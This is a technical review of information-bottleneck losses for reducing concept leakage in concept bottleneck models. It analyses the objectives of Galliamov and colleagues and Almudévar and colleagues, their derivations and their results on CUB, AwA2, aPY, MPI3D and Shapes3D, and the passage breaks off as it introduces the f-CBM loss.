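An information bottleneck is a training objective that keeps what a representation says about a target and penalises whatever else it keeps of the input. A weight, β, sets how much one counts against the other. Galliamov and colleagues apply the idea to the concept layer. An image network turns the photograph X into a list of features Z, a small network turns Z into the concept scores Ĉ, and the label predictor works from the scores. Training should maximise

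I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β·I(X;Ĉ)

An earlier version of the objective penalised I(X;Z), the information that the features Z keep about the photograph. That would also limit the scores Ĉ, which cannot contain more about the photograph than the features do. Galliamov and colleagues moved the penalty to the scores because irrelevant details that survive in Z could still pass into Ĉ.

Taken literally, the first term counteracts the third. In the paper's models, the features are a deterministic function of the photograph, and the scores depend on the photograph only through the features. I(Z;Ĉ) and I(X;Ĉ) are therefore equal, so the objective becomes I(Ĉ;Y) + (1 − β)·I(X;Ĉ). For any β below 1, it rewards scores that keep more information about the photograph.

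This does not happen in practice because Galliamov and colleagues use one symbol for both the scores and the true concept labels. When they turn I(Z;Ĉ) into a loss, they compare the model's predictions with the labels, so the term becomes the ordinary concept loss. This loss rewards only information about the labels.

The term I(Ĉ;Y) causes a different problem, because it rewards information about the species whether or not the concepts contain it. In the four-bird example, the "black wings" score also separated crows from ravens, and it separated sky from leaves behind the other two species. Each of these signals adds 0.5 bits to I(X;Ĉ). With β = 0.5, the value Galliamov and colleagues chose for their experiments, the last two terms of the objective come to:

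| What the score contains | I(X;Ĉ) | I(Ĉ;Y) | I(Ĉ;Y) − 0.5·I(X;Ĉ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| The concept and the background | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| The concept and crow or raven | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.75 |
| All three | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.5 |

All four scores give the right concept label, so the concept loss barely distinguishes them. The objective discourages the background signal, but the objective is highest for the score that tells crows from ravens, which leaks information about the task label. This leaked information adds as much to I(Ĉ;Y) as to I(X;Ĉ), so keeping it raises the objective at any β below 1.

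### Scores with a mean and a spread

I(X;Ĉ) is finite only if the scores are noisy, so Galliamov and colleagues attach two single-layer heads to the features. For the birds, each head outputs 112 numbers, one per concept. One head gives the mean μ of each score and the other gives its standard deviation σ. The model then draws a random number ε from a standard bell curve and sets

Ĉ = μ + σ·ε

Because the randomness is all in ε, gradients can still pass through Ĉ to μ and σ.

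The scores here are logits, so probabilities of 0.99 for crows and 0.97 for ravens become 4.6 and 3.5. Without noise, a label predictor can always tell these apart. With noise of σ = 1, the best possible guess of the species is right 71% of the time. But the encoder can restore the leak by raising the mean for crows to 8.5, which makes the best guess right 99% of the time. This barely changes the concept loss, because both logits still correspond to a high probability that the wings are black. Noise therefore removes a leak only if training also keeps the means close together relative to σ.

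### The bounded loss

To get a loss they can compute, Galliamov and colleagues first write each mutual information as a difference between entropies:

- I(Z;Ĉ) = H(Ĉ) − H(Ĉ|Z)
- I(Ĉ;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Ĉ)
- I(X;Ĉ) = H(Ĉ) − H(Ĉ|X)

The objective is then

H(Y) + (1 − β)·H(Ĉ) − H(Y|Ĉ) − H(Ĉ|Z) + β·H(Ĉ|X)

"Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models" replaces the terms of the objective one at a time, in such a way that the total can only get smaller. The result is a lower bound on the objective, so raising it in training also raises the minimum value the objective is guaranteed to have.

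1. H(Ĉ|X) is at least H(Ĉ|Z), because the photograph affects the scores only through the features. With this replacement, the last two terms combine into −(1 − β)·H(Ĉ|Z).
2. A predictor's cross-entropy is never below the true uncertainty. The task loss can therefore stand in for H(Y|Ĉ), and the concept loss for H(Ĉ|Z).
3. H(Y) is never negative and does not depend on the model, so it can go.
4. H(Ĉ) is at least H(Ĉ|Z), which replaces it.

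With the sign reversed, so that training minimises it, the bounded loss is

task loss + (1 − β)·[concept loss − H(Ĉ|Z)]

In step 1, the compression term cancels part of the reward for I(Z;Ĉ) and disappears, leaving β only in the factor 1 − β on the concept terms. If Ĉ means the true concept labels, each training image has one fixed set of labels, so the entropy in the brackets is zero. The loss is then the ordinary joint loss of Koh and colleagues with λ = 1 − β. A higher β reduces the penalty for wrong concept predictions, which should encourage leakage. At β = 1, the loss no longer includes the concepts.

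The code differs from this because it uses the entropy of the noisy scores. Apart from a constant, the entropy of a bell curve is the logarithm of its standard deviation, so Galliamov and colleagues use the sum of log σ over all concepts:

task loss + (1 − β)·[concept loss − Σ log σᵢ]

If σᵢ is the output of the second head, as the paper's notation suggests, this loss rewards noise. The means do not appear in the new term, so it does not stop the encoder from moving them apart. Since 1 − β also multiplies this term, a higher β weakens the reward for noise.

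The entropy term also made training unstable. When its gradient reached the image network, a soft, jointly trained model identified bird species with only 60.8% accuracy. Clipping the gradient, which caps its size, raised accuracy to 66.3% at best, and blocking it from the image network raised accuracy to 72.6%. Galliamov and colleagues blocked the gradient in their main experiments. With the gradient blocked, the entropy term can change only the small heads, so the bounded form can compress only by adding noise to the scores, and no term in the loss directly trains the image network to discard information.

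### The loss with a mutual-information estimator

The other loss stops earlier in the derivation. Galliamov and colleagues replace the two conditional entropies with the task and concept losses but leave I(X;Ĉ) as it is. Without constants, the estimator form is

task loss + concept loss + β·I(X;Ĉ)

This does penalise what the scores keep of the photograph, and a higher β penalises it more. Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models drops H(Ĉ), the entropy of the scores, as one of its constants, although it depends on the encoder, unlike the entropy of the true labels. The paper justifies this with a measurement on the birds, where the entropy of the scores settled early in training and then hardly changed.

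*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* estimates I(X;Ĉ) with a method from *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The method compares how likely a sampled score is given its own photograph with how likely it is given photographs drawn at random. Suppose a photograph has a mean of 3 for black wings, σ is 1 for every photograph, and the sampled score is 3.5. The bell curve around 3 has a height of 0.352 at 3.5. Four randomly chosen photographs have means of −3, −1, 2 and 4, and the average height of their curves at 3.5 is 0.120. The score is therefore 2.9 times as likely given its own photograph, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.07 nats. The estimate is the average of this logarithm over many photographs and samples, and it falls when the means move closer together or the noise grows.

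Galliamov and colleagues use 64 samples for this estimate, with batches of 128 images. That is very few for 112 scores at once. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) cites a proof that the number of samples needed for a good estimate of this kind grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The estimate may still push training in a useful direction, but its value in nats is unreliable.

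### Leakage on the birds

The experiments used three data sets:

- CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used.
- AwA2, with 37,322 images of 50 animal species and 45 concepts.
- aPY, with about 15,000 images in 32 varied classes.

Galliamov and colleagues trained the image network only on CUB. For the other two data sets they used image features that someone else had computed, so no penalty could change them.

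"Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models" counts six families of CBM, including hard and soft models with joint or independent training, and the probabilistic CBM. IntCEM is a concept embedding model that trains with simulated human corrections, and AR-CBM, from Havasi and colleagues, predicts the concepts one after another. The main measures of leakage were OIS, for impurity in single units, and NIS, for impurity spread over many units. Both are multiplied by 100 here, and the second number in each pair is for the bounded form.

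| Model on CUB | Species accuracy (%) | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0 → 65.4 | 4.31 → 2.59 | 65.03 → 60.02 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 68.9 | 3.77 → 3.58 | 65.15 → 64.95 |
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.7 | 4.69 → 2.01 | 66.25 → 62.32 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 71.8 → 74.1 | 4.30 → 2.43 | 64.22 → 60.29 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.8 | 8.74 → 6.15 | 75.41 → 69.96 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 → 77.7 | 3.90 → 2.84 | 62.30 → 59.84 |

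The estimator form gave almost the same results. For the soft joint model its OIS was 2.00 and its NIS 62.31.

The fall in OIS for the soft joint model, from 4.69 to 2.01, is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.07. The fall in its NIS is less certain, since the standard deviations are about 2. In the hard independent model, OIS fell by 0.19 with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.76, so it may not have changed. Since an independently trained encoder receives no gradient from the task, the penalties seem to mainly reduce leakage that joint training would otherwise create. However, according to an appendix, Galliamov and colleagues trained only models that pass on soft concepts, so it is unclear how they built the "hard" ones in this comparison.

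Galliamov and colleagues also removed half of the concepts, which makes leaked information more useful to the model. In the harshest version, they removed the groups of concepts that were most informative about the species. The soft joint model's OIS rose to 16.29 without a penalty and 13.26 with the bounded form. The penalty therefore reduced OIS by only 19%, compared with 57% when all the concepts were present. When they removed concepts at random, the reduction was 16%. A penalised model without its most useful concepts has nearly three times the OIS of an unpenalised model with all of them. This fits the argument that missing concepts drive leakage, and it suggests that the penalty is least effective when leaked information would help the model most.

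For AwA2 and aPY, the appendix reports lower OIS for every penalised model, but these numbers look unreliable. The AwA2 rows for the unpenalised AR-CBM and probabilistic CBM repeat the CUB rows exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. The AwA2 and aPY tables are also nearly identical, with averages that differ by no more than about 0.1 even where the standard deviations are close to 2. Two data sets with different images, classes and concepts are very unlikely to produce such similar results, so nearly all of the reliable evidence comes from CUB.

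### Better accuracy with less leakage?

Making a concept layer purer should usually lower accuracy, or at best leave it unchanged, so the gains in the table need an explanation. Galliamov and colleagues attribute them to the penalty, which they say ties the concepts more closely to the answer. If that were right, the models that lost the most leakage should have gained the most accuracy. But the hard independent model had the biggest gain on CUB, 4.5 points, with hardly any change in OIS. The soft joint model gained 1.9 points, although its OIS fell by more than half.

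Some of the gains may also come from how the comparison was set up. The accuracies of the unpenalised models come from earlier papers, although Galliamov and colleagues say that their own runs came within one standard deviation of them. The results also vary more than the reported standard deviations suggest. The hard independent model with the estimator form has an accuracy of 69.1% in the main table and 67.9% in an extended table in the appendix, and its standard deviation rounds to zero in both.

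Longer training raised accuracy much more than the penalty did. The main CBM experiments ran for 100 passes over the data. With 1,000 passes, the plain soft joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, close to the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues reported for joint training. Adding the penalty raised it to 80.6% with the bounded form and 81.0% with the estimator form. Galliamov and colleagues did not report leakage for these longer runs, so the fall in OIS is known only for models that had not finished learning the task.

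Results on the other data sets were mixed. On AwA2, the bounded form lowered accuracy in four of seven models, and the estimator form in three. On aPY, the soft joint model gained 5.3 points with the bounded form and 6.3 with the estimator form. Some penalised models on aPY also beat an ordinary network without concepts, which had 86.6% accuracy, but IntCEM and AR-CBM did so even without the penalty.

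### Accuracy at different penalty weights

If the penalty causes the fall in leakage, changing its weight should change the amount of leakage. Galliamov and colleagues trained soft joint models with six values of β between 0.10 and 0.90. Accuracy hardly moved:

| Data set | Lowest accuracy at any β | Highest accuracy at any β |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| AwA2 | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| aPY | 85.0% | 85.8% |

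They call the result inconclusive and chose β = 0.5. Their appendices give concept and task accuracy for each β but not OIS or NIS, so the leakage results cover only one penalty weight.

Flat accuracy does not show that the penalty is idle. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, explain why accuracy should be flat when each input has exactly one correct label. Scores cannot contain more information about the species than about the photograph, so

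I(Ĉ;Y) − β·I(X;Ĉ) ≤ (1 − β)·I(Ĉ;Y) ≤ (1 − β)·H(Y)

A layer that identifies the species and contains nothing else reaches this limit for every β between 0 and 1. Changing β within that range changes the value of the objective but leaves the best solution the same. The concept loss does not alter this on CUB, because the concept labels there depend only on the species, so a layer that identifies the species can satisfy both losses.

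The same proof shows that the objective does little to constrain individual units. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that any one-to-one recoding of the label is an equally good solution. The bird attributes identify the species almost perfectly, so a layer with one pure concept per unit would come very close to the optimum, and so would a layer with the same total information in which the "black wings" unit also encodes beak shape. The objective does not distinguish between these two layers, but OIS is supposed to measure the difference.

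Kolchinsky and colleagues also tested their argument on handwritten digits, using a noisy layer with two units. Without a penalty, the layer kept about 8 nats of information about the image. As soon as β rose above zero, this fell to about 2.3 nats, the entropy of the digit labels, without making predictions worse. Stronger penalties removed all the information once β reached about 0.45, although the theory predicts this at 1. If the estimator form behaved this way on the birds, I(X;Ĉ) would drop sharply while accuracy stayed flat.

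Galliamov and colleagues support their method with a theorem that gives the penalised model a tighter limit on its expected error if β is small enough. These experiments do not meet that condition. With the 4,796 training images of CUB and a confidence level of 95%, the formula requires β to be below about 0.002 even under the most favourable assumptions, but the smallest value they tried was 0.10. The theorem also covers only prediction error, not leakage.

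### The unpenalised model compressed more

Galliamov and colleagues tracked I(X;Ĉ) directly by plotting it against I(Ĉ;Y) during training, in a graph known as an information plane. For IntCEM, both penalties lowered I(X;Ĉ) and roughly preserved I(Ĉ;Y), as intended. The results for AR-CBM were noisy. For the soft joint model, which had the largest fall in OIS, I(X;Ĉ) was higher with the penalty than without it.

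"Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models" explains this as selective compression. According to the paper, plain CBMs "over-compress" and lose features that matter for the task, while the penalised models keep what predicts the species and drop only the noise. The paper cites Kawaguchi and colleagues for the view that less information is not always better.

A formula that Kawaguchi and colleagues use gives a way to check this. When the label follows from the input, or the layer depends on nothing but the input, the information splits into two parts:

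I(X;Ĉ) = I(Ĉ;Y) + I(X;Ĉ|Y)

The last term measures the information the scores keep about the photograph beyond the species. Under selective compression, this term falls while I(Ĉ;Y) rises. Galliamov and colleagues report that both the total and I(Ĉ;Y) rose in the soft joint model. This could happen whether the last term fell or rose, and they do not report the difference between the total and I(Ĉ;Y).

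All photographs of a species in CUB share the same concept labels, and there are 200 species, so the labels contain at most log 200, or 5.3 nats, of information about a photograph. The conference poster by Galliamov and colleagues plots the soft joint models on an axis from 4 to 7 nats. If the estimates are accurate, any value above 5.3 nats includes information that is not in the concept labels.

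Even a fall in the surplus would not show that leakage had fallen, because I(Ĉ;Y) may itself include leakage. A higher I(Ĉ;Y) could mean that the scores represent the concepts better, or that they encode the species in some other way. CTL, Parisini and colleagues' measure, compares how much information a score and its concept label each carry about the task. It could help distinguish the two cases, but Galliamov and colleagues do not report it. OIS and NIS do not use the task label, but they can still detect some leakage about the species on the bird data, because the species determines every concept.

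The work of Kawaguchi and colleagues only partly supports the explanation. They studied the gap between training and test performance, not whether a unit contains only its own concept. They found that I(X;Z) alone does not reliably predict this gap, because a compressed layer can come from an encoder that has overfitted its training data. In a test with 216 small networks, the correlation with the gap was 0.37 for I(X;Z), 0.38 for the surplus I(X;Z|Y), and 0.41 for the surplus combined with a measure of how much the encoder had absorbed from its training set.

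The finding may also be an artefact of measurement. The scores of a plain CBM have no noise, so any finite value of I(X;Ĉ) depends on the noise added to measure it. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) stresses that this makes consistent estimation necessary. The penalised models learn their own σ, while a plain model needs an assumed one. A larger assumed σ would make the plain model look more compressed without changing what it has learned.

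### Noise and reweighted losses

The two penalties had nearly identical effects on CUB even though only the estimator form contains I(X;Ĉ). This suggests that the effects come from something the penalties share, probably the noise in the scores. When each score varies at random, small differences such as the one between 0.99 and 0.97 are hard to use, so a label predictor is less likely to learn to depend on them. Lockhart and colleagues also report soft concepts without leaked information after switching off random parts of the encoder, with no penalty on mutual information.

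Noise does not explain everything, however, because the probabilistic CBM already represents each concept by a distribution and its OIS still fell from 4.30 to 2.43. The bounded form may have widened those distributions, but Galliamov and colleagues do not report σ for any model.

A different weight on the concept loss is another possible cause, because Parisini and colleagues found less leakage in CBMs that gave this loss more weight. At β = 0.5, the concept loss has a weight of 0.5 in the bounded form and 1 in the estimator form, but both have almost the same OIS, so the weight alone probably matters little here. It could still explain part of the difference from the plain models, whose concept weight Galliamov and colleagues do not state.

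A model with the same two heads and the same sampling, but without the entropy reward or the mutual-information penalty, would show the effect of the noise alone. The paper's tests of β include no such model. Measuring OIS at each β would also help, because raising β should have opposite effects on leakage under the two losses. In the estimator form, leakage should fall as β rises or level off early, as it did on the digits. In the bounded form, a higher β weakens both the concept loss and the reward for noise, so leakage should rise.

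## Tying each score to its own concept: Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models

Almudévar and colleagues replace the penalty on I(X;Ĉ) with one on I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that each score contains about the photograph beyond its own concept label. They call a model trained this way a Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model (MCBM). A score that perfectly matches its concept label has a penalty of zero, so a high penalty weight does not discourage the model from learning the concepts.

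That matters because, with either quantity, separating crows from ravens still reduces the total loss when the weight is below 1. Raising the weight on I(X;Ĉ) above 1 removes the incentive to leak, but the penalty then also exceeds the task's gain from the black-wings information, so only the concept loss preserves that information. Conditioning on the concept label avoids this conflict.

### From conditional information to a squared distance

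The image network in an MCBM outputs a mean μⱼ for each concept, and the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the score for any one photograph follows a bell curve centred on μⱼ. If the score for black wings is pure, any two photographs that both show black wings, or both don't, have the same bell curve.

The conditional information measures how far the encoder is from this. It is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between each photograph's curve and the average curve of all photographs with the same concept label. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical.

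The average curve is awkward to compute, since it depends on every photograph and changes whenever the encoder does. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a fixed bell curve centred on a target tⱼ, which is +3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This can only make the average divergence larger:

average KL to the fixed curve = I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) + KL(average curve ‖ fixed curve)

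The last term is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the leak, and pushing it to zero pushes the leak to zero. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres:

penalty for concept j = ½(μⱼ − tⱼ)²

Apart from the weight on the concept loss, the training loss is then

task loss + concept loss + γ·Σ ½(μⱼ − tⱼ)²

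where γ is the penalty weight. Training needs no adversary and no separate estimator of mutual information.

Targets of ±3 keep the concept easy to read despite the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes a score of +3 below zero only about once in 740 draws. But the same noise makes two black-winged birds with means of 3.1 and 2.9 almost impossible to tell apart.

The paper's derivation uses the fixed values as targets, but a footnote to the list of penalty weights describes a small neural network that produces the target from the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, this makes little difference to leakage, because a network whose only input is the label can output only two values. Training could move those values further apart, but all black-winged birds would still share one target.

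### What the penalty does to crows and ravens

In the models of Galliamov and colleagues, an encoder could overcome the noise by moving the means for crows and ravens apart, but fixed targets penalize this. Suppose the encoder starts with means of 4.6 for crows and 3.5 for ravens, which correspond to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97. The two birds are equally common, and both have a target of 3.

| Mean for crows | Mean for ravens | Average penalty | Best guess of the species |
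|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.70 nats | 71% |
| 3.55 | 2.45 | 0.15 nats | 71% |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.13 nats | 99% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 nats | 50% |

In the first row, most of the penalty comes from the two means being too high, which is harmless. The second row shows that the encoder can shift both down by 1.05 without losing any of the distinction between them. The remaining penalty comes from the leak. To identify the species 99% of the time, the encoder must move the means 5 apart, which makes the penalty about twenty times as large as in the second row.

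The penalty also covers leaks that can't be detected from any single score. In the parity example, where the species can be worked out only from the wing and beak scores together, CTL and ICL are both zero. The MCBM penalty is positive because it measures how far each photograph's means are from their targets, regardless of the pattern. Parity is an inefficient way to leak through noise. If the encoder shifts two scores by 0.1 in a parity pattern, the best guess is right only 50.3% of the time. Shifting a single score by 0.1 directly towards the label makes the best guess right 54% of the time, with half the penalty.

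This follows from a general property of the loss. The noise on different scores is independent, so the penalties add up to a bound on everything the layer leaks:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(X;Ĉ|C) ≤ average of Σ ½(μⱼ − tⱼ)²

A trained probe gives only a lower bound on the leak, while the summed penalty, measured on held-out photographs, gives an upper bound on what any classifier could find. Both bounds apply to the noisy scores, and someone with access to the means could tell 3.1 from 2.9 every time.

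### Blurred photographs

Even an unlimited penalty weight does not remove every leak, because a photograph may not settle whether a concept is present. Suppose a bird is so blurred that the wings are black with a probability of 0.6. The encoder does not know whether its target is +3 or −3. The mean with the smallest expected squared distance is

μ = 3(2p − 1)

where p is the probability that the concept is present. The blurred bird gets a mean of 0.6, and one with p = 0.9 gets 2.4. The scores therefore still show how certain the encoder is, and a larger γ does not change this, since the penalty itself is smallest at these values.

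An MCBM could still leak on a data set like that of Lockhart and colleagues, where such uncertainty is the main clue to the task label. The penalty should therefore leave the least leakage on images where every concept is clearly visible, and more on photographs with poor light, hidden parts or disputed annotations.

### Results on controlled images and on photographs

Almudévar and colleagues tested MCBMs on five data sets, which included:

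- MPI3D, with images of a robot arm holding an object, where factors such as colour and size vary separately.
- Shapes3D, the computer-drawn solids in coloured rooms that Parisini and colleagues call 3dshapes.
- CIFAR-10, with small photographs of ten kinds of object.
- CUB, the bird photographs. The 112 attributes fall into 27 groups, and the concept layer covered 12 of them.

The main measure of leakage was URR, the share of the uncertainty about a non-concept factor that the scores remove once the concept labels are known. For factors related to the task, it came out as follows:

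| Data set | Ordinary CBM | MCBM |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% |

The penalty removed all the measured leakage on MPI3D, about a third on CUB and only a twentieth on CIFAR-10. The paper claims that each score keeps only the information relevant to its own concept. This is true for MPI3D's controlled images, as far as URR can detect, but not for CIFAR-10.

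Uncertain concepts would produce a difference in this direction. MPI3D's factors were set when the images were made, so an encoder can learn them almost perfectly, whereas scores for photographs are likely to retain some of the encoder's uncertainty. A penalty weight that was too low for CIFAR-10 would have the same effect. Raising γ further could separate the two explanations, since it should remove leakage that remains because it helps with the task, but not leakage that comes from uncertain concepts.

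The CUB result is also hard to interpret because there was so little measured leakage to begin with. If the concept labels come from a majority vote within each species, as in the work of Koh and colleagues, a large enough set of labels nearly identifies the species. Little uncertainty then remains about anything else that depends on the species, so URR becomes a ratio of two small numbers.

### Why a purer layer can lose accuracy

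Task accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9% on MPI3D and from 77.6% to 73.5% on the bird dataset. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a loss is unavoidable when the concepts do not determine the task label.

Their argument follows from what purity means. A pure score depends on the photograph only through the concept label, plus noise. Noise adds nothing about the answer, so

I(Y;Ĉ) ≤ I(Y;C)

and no label predictor that uses only the scores can be right more often than the best predictor that uses the true concept labels. In the four-bird example, someone who knows only whether the wings are black has two species left to choose from and is right half the time. The leaky score separates crows from ravens and so allows 75%. A penalty that removes the leak has to bring accuracy down by 25 points, however well the rest of the training goes.

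The drop in accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9% therefore shows that the ordinary CBM's almost perfect answers on MPI3D depended mostly on information missing from the named concepts. Someone reading the concept scores as an explanation would have been badly misled. The penalty is unlikely to have lowered accuracy by damaging the concepts themselves, since the squared distance pulls each score towards a value that clearly indicates its concept.

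The cause of the 4.1-point loss on the birds is less certain. Leaving out 15 of the 27 attribute groups may have made the concepts insufficient to identify the species. But some concepts are also hard to determine from the photographs, and an encoder that recognises the species more reliably than the wing colour can put extra information about the species in the concept scores to compensate for its errors. A penalty that removes this information lowers accuracy even if the true concept labels would have identified the bird.

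Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that strict purity reduces accuracy and concludes that it is the wrong goal. He points out that CBMs rely on a tacit assumption that I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning that the photograph adds almost no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. A classifier that has to recognise reptiles violates this assumption if nobody annotated scales. Annotating many concepts is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a future task will need. He argues that collecting concepts automatically from language models or image-text models does not solve the problem, because the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. These methods also need concepts that people can put into words and a model that covers the field. In his experiment with different numbers of bird concepts, missing concepts reduced accuracy more in independently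 trained CBMs, which limit leakage about the task, than in other CBMs.

He adds that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong. If the label predictor uses only pure concept scores, a person can trace any prediction, right or wrong, back to those concepts, though the concepts cannot explain the true label. The MPI3D model at 24.9% is useless as a classifier, but the designer can see from its failure that the concept set is inadequate, which the 99.9% result hid.

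### Gains in one paper, losses in the other

Galliamov and colleagues, by contrast, reported that both forms of their penalty raised species accuracy on the birds in all seven models they tested, although the gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points for soft concepts with independent training.

The two sets of results are compatible because purity only sets an upper limit on accuracy. The full set of bird attributes identifies the species almost perfectly, so a pure layer could in principle be almost perfectly accurate. Galliamov and colleagues' best penalised model reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for their ordinary network. A model this far below its limit can become both purer and more accurate if the penalty also helps it learn.

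The two losses also treat information about the species differently. The objective of Galliamov and colleagues rewards such information even when the concepts lack it, while the MCBM loss can be set so that the penalty for including it outweighs the benefit. We would therefore expect the first to raise accuracy and the second to lower it, at least when concepts are missing.

Galliamov and colleagues say the changes on AwA2, their set of animal images, are small because the data set is simple and leaves little room for improvement. Concept accuracy there fell in several models, for example from 97.9% to 96.6% for hard concepts with independent training and the bounded form of the loss. A squared distance to a target that depends on the concept label pushes concept accuracy up instead, since it acts as a second concept loss. An experiment that removed half of the concepts and reported both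 accuracy and leakage would distinguish the two methods better than either paper's main results do, because a layer in that setting can't lose its leakage and keep its accuracy.

### Models that pass on only zeros and ones

To decide how much accuracy a pure layer should lose, one needs an estimate of how accurately the concepts alone can predict the label. Almudévar and colleagues include two models with a strict bottleneck, whose label predictors receive only yes-or-no values.

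The first is the autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues. They attribute the accuracy gap between hard and soft models partly to missing concepts and partly to concept predictors that are too simple. An ordinary hard CBM predicts each concept separately from the photograph. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a bird with black wings and a strong beak or one with neither. Sampling the two concepts separately gives one feature without the other half the time, even though no such bird is possible here. The autoregressive model predicts the wings first and uses the result to predict the beak, so it produces only the two combinations that occur. The label predictor still receives only zeros and ones.

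The second baseline, a stochastic CBM that Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the slowness of predicting concepts one after another. Makonnen and colleagues explain that it learns a joint distribution over the concepts' logits. It can draw all the logits at once and still capture which concepts tend to occur together.

Hard values can leak information through mistakes, as described earlier, so these models only approximate the limit that the concept labels set. The approximation should be good when nearly all concept predictions are right. A model that beats both baselines by a wide margin on such data is very likely using something other than the named concepts.

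### An impure layer with a low URR

On Shapes3D, an MCBM with a low penalty weight has a URR of 2.5%, which suggests a nearly pure layer. Yet it predicts the task label with 100% accuracy, while models with a strict bottleneck reach about 30%.

The task is to name the object's shape. galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.shapes3d* specifies 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 combinations of factors in the full data set, with four possible shapes, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The strict models do only slightly better. The concepts contain almost no information about the shape, so the MCBM must get it from other information in the scores.

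URR misses this because, on Shapes3D, it covers the colours of the wall and the floor but not the shape. A score can contain no information about either colour and still reveal the label. This is an inference from the reported accuracies and the way the label is built. Measuring I(Y;Ĉ|C), which is how Ragkousis and Parbhoo define the leak, would confirm or refute it.

The leak about the label can be estimated roughly from the accuracies. If someone who knows the concept labels can identify the shape at most 30% of the time, at least log₂(1/0.30), or 1.7 bits, of uncertainty about the shape remains. The MCBM's scores remove essentially all of it, so the leak is at least 1.7 bits out of a possible 2. By comparison, a colour with ten equally common values has 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so a URR of 2.5% amounts to about 0.08 bits.

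A weak penalty should produce this combination. The penalty for deviating from a target is the same whatever the deviation encodes, but only information that helps predict the label reduces the task loss. The encoder can therefore best lower its total loss by dropping information about the walls and floors and using its deviations to encode the shape. A low URR on factors that don't help predict the label doesn't show that the penalty has removed the leak that most reduces the task loss.

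### One small shift in each of 112 scores

The shape information may also be hard to find in any single score. Suppose a model has 112 concept scores and must predict a yes-or-no label unrelated to the concepts. The encoder shifts every mean to 0.1 above its target if the answer is yes and 0.1 below if it is no. A score for black wings with a target of 3 then has a mean of 3.1 or 2.9.

For one score, the penalty is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 nats. A classifier that sees only this score has to detect a shift of 0.1 in noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its best possible accuracy is Φ(0.1), or 54%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

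Adding up the deviations of n scores makes the signal n times as large, while independent noise grows only with the square root of n. The best accuracy is therefore Φ(0.1 × √n):

| Scores used | Total penalty | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 nats | 54% |
| 10 | 0.05 nats | 62% |
| 50 | 0.25 nats | 76% |
| 112 | 0.56 nats | about 85% |

A linear label predictor can do this addition, so the leak does not require a complicated second half of the network. Someone inspecting the units one by one would find 112 nearly pure scores. CTL averages over single scores and would be about 0.007 here, well below the 0.05 that Skirzyński and colleagues measured for an ordinary CBM whose label predictor did not use the surplus. ICL would be even smaller, because two scores share only about 0.00005 nats. URR would not register the leak unless the label was related to one of its factors.

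The summed penalty is the same whether the leak is spread across scores or concentrated in one. A single score would have to move by 1.06 to give the same 85%, which also incurs a penalty of 0.56 nats. The loss therefore does not favour a concentrated leak, which a person could find and fix. On Shapes3D, a leak of 1.7 bits requires a total penalty of at least 1.2 nats. Averaging the penalty over the scores can make this total look negligible.

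### How large the weight has to be

The same calculation shows that when the photographs determine every concept, a leak can lower the task loss by at most I(Y;Ĉ|C), and the summed penalty is at least that large. If γ is 1 or more, leaking therefore never lowers the total loss, which is the task loss plus γ times the penalty. If γ is below 1, a small enough leak does lower it, because for very small shifts the gain almost equals the unweighted penalty.

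For the yes-or-no label above, one can work out how far an ideal encoder would shift its scores, ignoring the slight change in concept loss:

| γ | Shift in each of 112 scores | Accuracy from one score | Accuracy from all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 53% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 57% | 97% |

A weight of 0.1 therefore leaves the answer almost completely readable, even though each unit on its own looks nearly harmless. The threshold of 1 also depends on how the code scales the loss. If the code averages the penalty over 112 concepts instead of summing it, the weight must be 112 to have the same effect. A designer who then copies a weight from a model with ten concepts will unknowingly get a much weaker penalty.

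## Training directly against a leakage score: the f-CBM loss

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts a leakage measure directly into the training loss. The measure, CTL, is how much more information a single score carries about the task label than its concept label does, averaged over the scores. The model, f-CBM, processes images and text with CLIP, a pretrained network that represents both in the same vector space.

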